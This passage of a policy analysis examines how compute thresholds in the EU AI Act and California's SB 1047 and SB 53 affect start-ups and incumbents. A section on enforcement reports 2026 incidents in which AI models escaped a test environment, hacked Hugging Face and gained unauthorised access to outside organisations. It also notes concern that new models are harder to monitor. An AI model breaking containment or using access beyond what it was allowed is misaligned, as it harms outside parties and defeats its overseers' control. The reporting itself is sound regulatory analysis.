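and costs about $170,000 at $2 per H100-hour. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the original, so the start-up has added about 0.3%. Its own training exceeds 10^23, but it does not become a provider. To reach a third, it would have to use about 1.27 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of nearly $18 million. If it did, it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model, because the original was already in that tier, and would have to notify the Commission and carry out all the Article 55 duties.

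The result is different when the original model is below the 10^25 threshold. Suppose the start-up chooses Llama 3 70B, which was trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It becomes a provider after adding 2.1 × 10^24, or about $3 million of compute. At first its duties cover only the modification, so it must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. But under the guidelines, a developer that starts from existing weights should also include the compute used to train those weights in the cumulative total. On a plain reading, the start-up crosses 10^25 once it has added a total of 3.7 × 10^24 operations, at a cost of about $5 million. This reading is open to argument because the guidelines' discussion of modifiers deals only with original models that are already systemic-risk models.

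Under these rules, a company that builds on a very large open-weight model can have fewer duties than one that trains its own model with the same compute. For example, a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify the largest Llama model and stay just under the one-third threshold, but training a new model with that compute would bring the full set of duties. The one-third test is only indicative, however. The Commission is looking for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

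A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute must instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The lower threshold equals about $46,000 of compute, which an ordinary fine-tuning project could exceed. A start-up therefore has a reason to choose models whose developers publish training compute, or at least parameter and token counts. The Commission expected few modifications to meet the one-third test in 2025, but expected the number to grow as companies spend more on later stages of training.

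### Relief for small firms and open-weight developers

An open-weight developer gets relief only if its licence is free and open-source in the Commission's sense. Anyone must be able to use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires users above a certain size to get further permission, as Meta's Llama 3 licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer may still sell optional support or premium versions, so a start-up can earn money while giving its model away.

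An open-weight model loses this relief once it enters the systemic-risk tier. Its developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, but some are harder to carry out because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see how people use them.

The Act gives small companies little relief. Its recitals call for simplified compliance by small firms, and under Article 56, reporting commitments in the Code should reflect a participant's size and capacity. But the documentation rules in Annex XI vary with "the size and risk profile of the model", so they don't help a small company with a large model. Article 55 does not exempt providers on the basis of revenue or number of employees. A start-up with 40 staff and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations must, like Google, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report incidents and keep the model secure.

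The maximum fine is also larger relative to revenue for small providers. It is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a start-up with €20 million in sales could be fined up to three-quarters of its revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company, but an investor assessing the risk would notice the figure.

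The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did little to change this. It extended several of the Act's small-firm measures to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees. The European Commission estimated that this would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies. The measures mostly concern AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, and leave the systemic-risk duties unchanged.

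Under the Act's transitional rules, providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, while newer models had to comply from the start. This difference is a temporary barrier to entry by both Bain's and Stigler's definitions. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, so updated versions of an older model get the same extra time. The advantage shrinks each time an incumbent replaces an old model with one trained from scratch.

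The Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not offered a systemic-risk model before August 2025, so that they could launch on time. This is the closest the EU rules come to a concession for entrants whose models exceed the threshold, but it is a statement about enforcement and gives them no legal exemption.

### Clark's prediction

In March 2024 Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had expected when it drafted the law. Clark reasoned that few companies had spent $100 million on a training run but many had spent $10 million, and guessed that one of the latter was Mistral, which had released Mistral Large the month before.

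The prediction has held up well for AI models. The Commission named two models in December 2023. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The evidence on companies is weaker, because a single developer can release several models above the threshold. It is also unclear how surprised lawmakers were. They never published a forecast, and they gave the Commission the power to change the threshold, which suggests that they expected it to become outdated.

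The threshold's effect on market entry depends on who the additional companies are. If Clark was right about Mistral Large, a start-up less than a year old crossed the threshold within three months of the political deal, before any of the duties applied. That would show how quickly a newcomer could reach 10^25, but not whether the duties would have deterred it.

### The power to change the number

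Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Either can block the change within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time.

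The Commission has not used this power to change the 10^25 threshold. The amended text of July 27, 2026 still contains the original number, and the Omnibus that amended it dealt mainly with delayed rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany, two of the three governments that had resisted model-level rules in 2023, wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported, citing an internal note, that the threshold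 review was among the year's priorities but work on the wider systemic-risk criteria was not. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to an update.

If the threshold stays fixed, the rule gradually becomes stricter for developers who trail the leaders. Had the threshold risen fourfold a year since December 2023, roughly the rate at which leading models' training compute was growing up to May 2024, it would now be about 6.4 × 10^26. Raising it only to 10^26 would release from the presumption developers whose models cost between $14 million and $140 million in compute, many of whom are more likely to be challengers than leaders. Incumbents' smaller models would also be released, but incumbents would still need evaluators and security staff for their larger ones. A newcomer with one model in that range could avoid hiring such staff, unless the Commission designated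 the model under Annex XIII.

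## What providers and the AI Office have done under the EU rules

While the threshold review continues, the Commission has focused on getting providers to meet the duties that already apply. For a year it relied on a voluntary code and private talks. Since August 2026 it has been able to require answers from providers, and it has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

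The Commission published the Code of Practice on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers in the systemic-risk tier. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign have less administrative work and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. These benefits should matter most to a newcomer without a large legal team.

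About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, as Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show by other means that it complies, which it can afford more easily than a start-up could.

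By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories. By a rough count, half are start-ups or other young firms, such as Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Pleias and Writer. The rest include Google, IBM and Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company. The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

These signatures show that the Code did not deter small firms, but they are weak evidence about the 10^25 threshold. Most of the small signatories probably train their models with far less compute, so only the two lighter chapters affect them.

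xAI's decision is more informative. It signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties in some other way. In the summer of 2025 xAI was still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, and it accepted the chapter written for the systemic-risk tier while rejecting the two that apply to everyone. Its public complaint was mainly about copyright. For this newcomer, at least, the duties that depend on compute were apparently not the main objection. But xAI was unusually well funded, and a company with $50 million might have chosen differently.

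### A year of talks

During the first year of the systemic-risk duties, the Commission could not yet penalise providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced risks, and most of the relevant providers signed the Code and were putting it into practice. The Commission does not give the number of notifications or name the companies in the dialogues.

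The talks let providers find out what the AI Office expected before they could be fined for mistakes. This was useful to any newcomer that already had a model above the threshold. A company that crosses the threshold in 2027 will still be able to ask questions, because the AI Office calls the dialogues its first tool of choice and plans to continue them. However, the company will not get a year without penalties.

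Access to models was also voluntary during this period. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. Anthropic had declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. It did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, according to Agence Europe.

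Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people would join to monitor AI companies, from new firms to OpenAI and DeepSeek. That is still a small staff for this work, so the office will probably have to concentrate on the largest developers, which would give newcomers less scrutiny than the law allows.

### The powers that began in August 2026

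Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to:

- demand information and documents
- demand access to a model so that it can evaluate it
- require a provider to reduce a risk
- fine a provider
- restrict a model's sale, or have the provider withdraw or recall it

It says it may use these powers where the dialogues are not enough. Stan noted that a provider can be fined for refusing to provide information even if it has broken no other rule. Withdrawal would be the most severe measure for a newcomer with only one model to sell.

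The procedure for imposing fines was still unfinished two months later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten. Companies could see the Commission's case file only through outside advisers. If the Commission adopts the draft, a start-up under investigation would have to pay for those advisers and might have to tell investors for years that a fine was possible.

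The Commission also opened a dedicated channel for complaints from companies that build on another firm's model. It promises to treat these complaints as confidential (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Confidentiality matters to a start-up that depends on an incumbent's model and cannot risk an open dispute with its supplier.

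### The letters of August 24

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm, Prighter, represents model providers, so it saw the process firsthand, but it also sells help with that process.

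Two days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the safety questions had gone to some developers of the most advanced models and covered:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
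- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Virkkunen said that not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. That contact may have spared some companies a formal letter. Incumbents with policy staff in Brussels would find it easier to maintain than start-ups would, although OpenAI and Anthropic later received formal requests.

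The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

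Euractiv linked the total of more than 30 to the copyright questions, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests about copyright. Providers in both tiers have these duties, so the total may include companies whose models are far below 10^25. The Commission has not said how many recipients also got the Article 55 questions, the number that matters for judging the threshold.

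The newcomers also cannot be counted, because the Commission did not publish the recipients' names. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic, both incumbents, and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. The market has far fewer than 30 incumbents, so a good share of the letters must have gone to smaller or newer developers. Many of those developers were probably contacted about copyright.

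According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request to a company that did not answer the first, and could fine the company if it did not answer the second. A small firm that missed the first request would therefore have a chance to respond before being fined.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the dispute over testing

The safety questions followed two incidents the companies disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

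Regnier told reporters on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Regnier added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

By mid-October the AI Office was using its formal powers to ask about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two cases as an investigation. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. On October 9 Virkkunen told the Commission's panel of scientific experts that the first requests covered, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

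The Commission then asked both companies further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarised in late November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The investigations would be the first formal proceedings against providers of systemic-risk models, and would involve two of the companies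 best able to defend themselves.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

Whether the exemption covers testing before release also affects newcomers. If it does, a start-up could postpone some of its containment spending until it had a product to sell. If it does not, the start-up would need secure test environments while it still depended on investors' money. Most incumbents already have such environments, although the July incidents show that theirs were not secure enough.

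### Notifications, designations and the official list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. This list would be the best evidence of which developers are above the threshold. Some law-firm and machine-written web pages state that the Commission has published the list or has designated models below 10^25. The Commission's own pages on the Code, on its enforcement powers and on the start of enforcement do not mention a list or any designation. Either may still exist, but the claims link to no official document, so they are not a reliable basis for counting covered companies.

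Cornelißen reported that the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, so Regnier's answers in September did not help outsiders do the count themselves.

The Commission's Scientific Panel, which can prompt a designation, held its first meeting shortly before enforcement began. It has 60 members, and their expertise includes measuring compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can alert the AI Office to a model by a simple majority, or 31 votes if every member takes part. The alert must identify the provider and set out the relevant facts and reasons. The panel's special meeting on October 9 was about models escaping human control and how well people can monitor them, according to the European Commission. Neither subject has much to do with small developers below the threshold.

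Without an official list, estimates of who is covered depend on what developers publish and on outsiders' calculations. A newcomer cannot look up whether the Commission has put a rival's similar model in the upper tier, or whether it has accepted another company's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. Either precedent would help a start-up planning a training run slightly above the threshold.

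### Declarations that someone would have to check

In November 2026, three civil-society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote an open letter to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk's summary for the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for stricter AI rules. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute and evaluation results.

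The problem begins with the threshold itself. Providers calculate their own training compute, with the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow. A developer that had really used 1.4 × 10^25 operations could underestimate its total by 30% and arrive at

0.7 × 1.4 × 10^25 = 9.8 × 10^24

which is just below the threshold. At $2 per H100-hour, the true amount costs nearly $20 million and the declared amount less than $14 million. Companies in this range, where an honest error can change the result, are more likely to be growing newcomers than incumbents.

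The same margin makes it harder to tell whether the rule discourages growth. If many models have declared totals slightly below 10^25, their developers may have cut training short or may have chosen the lowest estimate they could defend.

If checking is weak, an honest newcomer above the threshold would carry costs that a rival could avoid by understating its compute. Stronger checking could create a different imbalance. An inspector could compare a start-up's declaration with billing records from the cloud company that rents it chips, but would depend much more on Google's internal records because Google runs its own chips in its own data centres.

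The letter also argues that stricter enforcement would benefit European companies. This is plausible for companies below the threshold, because their larger rivals would face closer checks. For a European newcomer above the threshold, the benefit would depend on whether the checks burdened its rivals more than they burdened the newcomer.

### Models kept out of the EU

Google's warning about slower deployment implied that some models would reach Europe late or never. However, the clearest case of Europeans losing a frontier model in 2026 resulted from a US order. The order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which also cut off users in Europe, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. The Commission said it was assessing the effect on European users and warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate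 against partners. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026), and called for faster action to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

Meta's earlier decisions are also evidence against the idea that the compute threshold keeps models out of the EU. In 2024 it offered its largest Llama 3 model there, although the model was well over the threshold. A few months later it withheld the Llama 3.2 models that could process images, even though the smaller one had only 11 billion parameters and was trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Meta said it was concerned about uncertainty in European regulation, particularly whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data.

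Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, likewise excluded companies based in the EU. The smaller of the two models it released, Scout, has 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens, which gives

6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24

operations, or about two-fifths of the threshold.

Meta made these decisions before the systemic-risk duties applied, so the decisions are not evidence of how developers have responded to those duties since. A company can also delay a European launch without explaining why. A newcomer that did this would attract less attention than Meta, and its absence would be harder to trace to any one law.

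## California's SB 1047 and the charge that it would protect incumbents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Investors, start-up founders and academics argued that it would protect the largest AI companies from competition, and Wiener rewrote it several times in response. The version that California's legislature passed in August combined the 10^26 threshold of Biden's executive order with duties closer to the EU's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, so no developer had to comply.

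### Who the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model became responsible for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The table shows how these tests changed during 2024.

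| Version | Model trained from scratch | Fine-tuned copy of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| March | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | No numerical line |
| Early June | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Responsibility moves to the fine-tuner above 25% of the original's compute |
| Late June | Same, but an agency may change the compute figure from 2027 | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
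| August | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |

The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, covered any model likely to match a model trained with 10^26 operations on common benchmarks. That clause was the worst part of the bill for newcomers, because a company that matched the leaders with a tenth of the compute would still have been covered. Wiener removed the clause in June and added the $100 million test, a change that MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes as an attempt to spare smaller developers.

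The bill covered a new model only if it met both the compute test and the cost test, so coverage depended on whichever was harder to meet. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, the compute test was harder. At Clark's estimate of $69 million, the cost test was harder, because a developer could have used about 1.45 × 10^26 operations before its costs reached $100 million.

The $10 million test for fine-tuning would have changed little at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost $21 million to $42 million on the same estimates. It would have mattered more from 2027, when a state agency would have begun updating both compute figures annually. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation, so a company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have stayed exempt however low the agency set the compute figures.

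Other changes in August also responded to start-ups' concerns. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, lists them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates and the plan for a new regulatory agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

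Wiener also dropped a rule that would have made developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices. As written, the rule was the bill's most direct protection for small customers, but both start-ups and large companies objected to it. One likely reason is that it allowed discounts for universities, public bodies and non-commercial research but not for start-ups, which often depend on cheap computing from cloud companies.

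### Duties beyond reporting

Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- secure it against sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the training and every copy under its control
- write, follow and publish, with redactions, a protocol for testing the model and managing its risks

The tests had to look for "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model, or use it internally for ordinary purposes, if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. After release, the developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year. From 2026, the developer also had to pay an independent auditor every year.

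Biden's order had only required developers to report information. SB 1047 would have required them to judge whether their own models were safe enough to release, though they would not have needed a licence. The state's attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. The maximum civil penalty was 10% of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $140 million to train, the maximum would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one, plus any damages. A start-up with no revenue would have faced the same maximum penalty as Google for a model with the same compute cost.

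A less noticed provision would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to find out whether a customer using enough compute to train a covered model intended to do so, and to be able to shut down the machines it rented. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and develop their own models, so a newcomer might have had to tell a competitor about its plans. The competitor could often have guessed those plans from the size of the order, but an incumbent with its own data centres would not have had to disclose its plans to a competitor at all.

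One clause would have protected start-ups rather than incumbents. It would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill onto its customers, so start-ups building on an incumbent's model could not have been made by contract to pay for the incumbent's failures.

### The claim that start-ups would cross the line

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told Wiener in an August 2 letter that training costs "routinely exceed" $100 million even for early-stage start-ups. As evidence, it cited the many start-ups, including several it had funded, that had raised well over that amount. But the bill's threshold applied to the cost of training each model, so a start-up that raised $300 million and spent $60 million on compute for each of three models would have had no duties under it.

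Over 140 companies signed a letter that the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised against the bill, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants.

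Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that a $100 million test reached "only large labs, not startups". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, made the same reply to Li in Fortune (2024). This was true of nearly all start-ups, probably including almost all signatories of the Y Combinator letter, but not of the best-funded ones, because the bill did not exempt companies for being young, small or unprofitable. If Newsom had signed it, Grok 3 would probably have made xAI one of the first developers covered. Andreessen Horowitz itself argued in 2025 for tests based on revenue.

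The argument about fixed costs applied to any start-up that did cross the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that the certification rules would increase concentration, because large companies had "armies of lawyers" while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. In Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, the law professor Mark Lemley also said that compliance systems are much harder for start-ups to set up than for "the Googles of the world". Neither estimated the cost of compliance.

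Wiener replied that the large labs had already publicly committed to the testing the bill required. This is a good answer to the complaint that the duties were impractical, but a weak answer to the charge that the bill would protect incumbents. If incumbents were already paying for the tests, the bill would have added little to their costs, while a newcomer that had made no such commitment would have paid the full cost.

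The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, made a different argument, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis. It objected that the bill treated the largest incumbents' models, and models built on them, more favourably than new models trained independently. The final text kept some of this difference. A company could spend tens of millions of dollars fine-tuning a covered model without taking on any duties under the bill, while a company that trained its own model for $110 million would take on all of them. This gave newcomers a reason to build on an incumbent's model, but only if they were planning training runs of that size.

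### The claim that incumbents would stop releasing open-weight models

A developer might keep a model's weights private if it feared liability for other people's misuse. Start-ups that build on open-weight models would then lose a cheap starting point and have to buy access to closed ones. This could happen even if no start-up reached the $100 million threshold, so Wiener's reply that the bill did not cover start-ups does not address the argument.

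Andrew Ng, the founder of the research group Google Brain, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad* that builders of large models could be liable when someone else used their models to do harm. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren warned that liability would discourage the model releases small firms depend on. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, said the bill would "limit startups' access to advanced models".

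The Assembly committee, which considered the bill's requirements "not onerous", conceded part of the point. In the June version, the original developer remained responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, that takes

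6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18

operations, about 25 million times less than the line at which responsibility passed to someone else.

Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's possession, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, made the same point to Li in *Dear Fei-Fei*. Andreessen Horowitz had correctly noted that the June text limited the duty this way only for modified copies, not for the covered model itself. The August text fixed this. Wiener also pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users limit such claims in practice.

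The August amendments narrowed the risk further. A developer was responsible only if its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm, and not if the attacker could have done as much harm without it. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative also excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, though this may have been a drafting error. Developers still had to test how others might make their models dangerous.

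The bill also would not have covered existing open-weight models. The largest of these, from Meta's Llama 3 family, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Meta could have released a model trained with more than twice as much compute without taking on any duties under the bill. Newcomers could still have built on models of that quality for free. The concern was reasonable for the larger models that the bill would have covered, because a developer would have had to release the weights, which can't be undone, before knowing what a court would consider reasonable care.

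The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, expected open models from abroad, probably from China, to overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The bill did not pass, and Chinese open-weight models took the lead anyway. Other causes were enough to produce the result, which weakens the prediction as an argument about the bill.

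### The claim that the number would date

Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting". Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the firm expected the number of covered models to at least triple within the year. It compared the bill with export controls from the 1990s that defined a supercomputer by its speed and would now apply to a smartphone.

The firm supported this forecast with three existing models that it believed exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and Wiener noted that no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26. The smartphone comparison also leaves out the bill's cost test. The export controls covered cheap devices because they measured only speed, whereas SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train, however much compute it used.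 As chip prices fell, developers could have used more compute before the bill applied to them.

Rising budgets, however, would have pushed more start-ups over the $100 million threshold as they tried to keep up with leading developers. The threshold was adjusted only for inflation, while those developers' spending on training was growing much faster. The agency could have exempted the start-ups by raising the compute threshold, but Andreessen Horowitz did not trust it to do so and complained that nothing constrained its discretion. The bill did require the agency to consider scientific literature, accepted standards and whether the models posed a significant risk, but not competition.

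### Large developers opposed the bill too

Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote to lawmakers objecting to the bill, and OpenAI came out against it in August. Groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed it from the start, months before start-ups became vocal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Wiener cited this opposition to reject the idea that tech giants had drafted the bill, saying that they "have not been cheerleading for this bill", Transformer reported.

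The bill drew support from less established developers. Anthropic, then three years old, asked for amendments and cautiously supported the bill after Wiener adopted many of them (Ghaffary, 2024). Elon Musk, whose start-up xAI was about to cross the threshold, said California should probably pass the bill. Fortune (2024) also listed various AI start-ups as supporters, though most of them, like most of the start-ups opposed, were too small for the bill to cover.

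An incumbent gains from a regulation if the business it takes from weakened rivals is worth more than its own compliance and liability costs. The large companies' opposition suggests that they did not expect to gain overall. But the bill could still have harmed newcomers, because a rule that costs an incumbent $20 million can also stop a smaller rival from growing. The companies also had other reasons to object. Meta gave its models away, so it was more exposed to liability for modified copies, and all of the companies wanted to avoid different rules in every state. Musk's support is somewhat better evidence that the bill would not have harmed newcomers, since xAI would have had to comply, but xAI could afford an evaluation team and most newcomers could not.

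### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom did not adopt the argument about incumbents in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which never mentions start-ups, competition or open-weight models. His main objection was that a framework aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

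Hooker had made the same objection to size-based regulation that summer, and it conflicts with the wish to protect small firms. If small models are also dangerous, the remedy is a lower threshold or a rule based on capabilities or uses, and either would cover companies that SB 1047 did not. Wiener had raised the threshold for coverage in response to start-ups' concerns, and each increase made the bill more open to Newsom's criticism.

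The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, doubted that this was Newsom's real reason for the veto, since a bill that also covered smaller models would have been even less likely to win his signature. That is probably true, given the opposition from start-ups. The veto message somewhat supports this view, because Newsom worried in the same sentence about curtailing innovation.

SB 1047 never took effect, so the predictions about start-ups' legal bills and incumbents' willingness to share their models remain untested. Its design influenced Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which kept the 10^26-operation compute threshold but dropped independent audits and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed these changes partly to opponents' concerns.

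## California's SB 53 and its first year

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious accidents, but lets them decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It was the first US law of its kind, so 2026 offers the earliest American evidence of what happens when a 10^26 threshold is in force.

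In the findings of SB 53 (*Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), the California Legislature states the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also warns that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may be necessary then.

### What each tier has to do

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations or has started training one. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

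| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer, $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | No | Yes |
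| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

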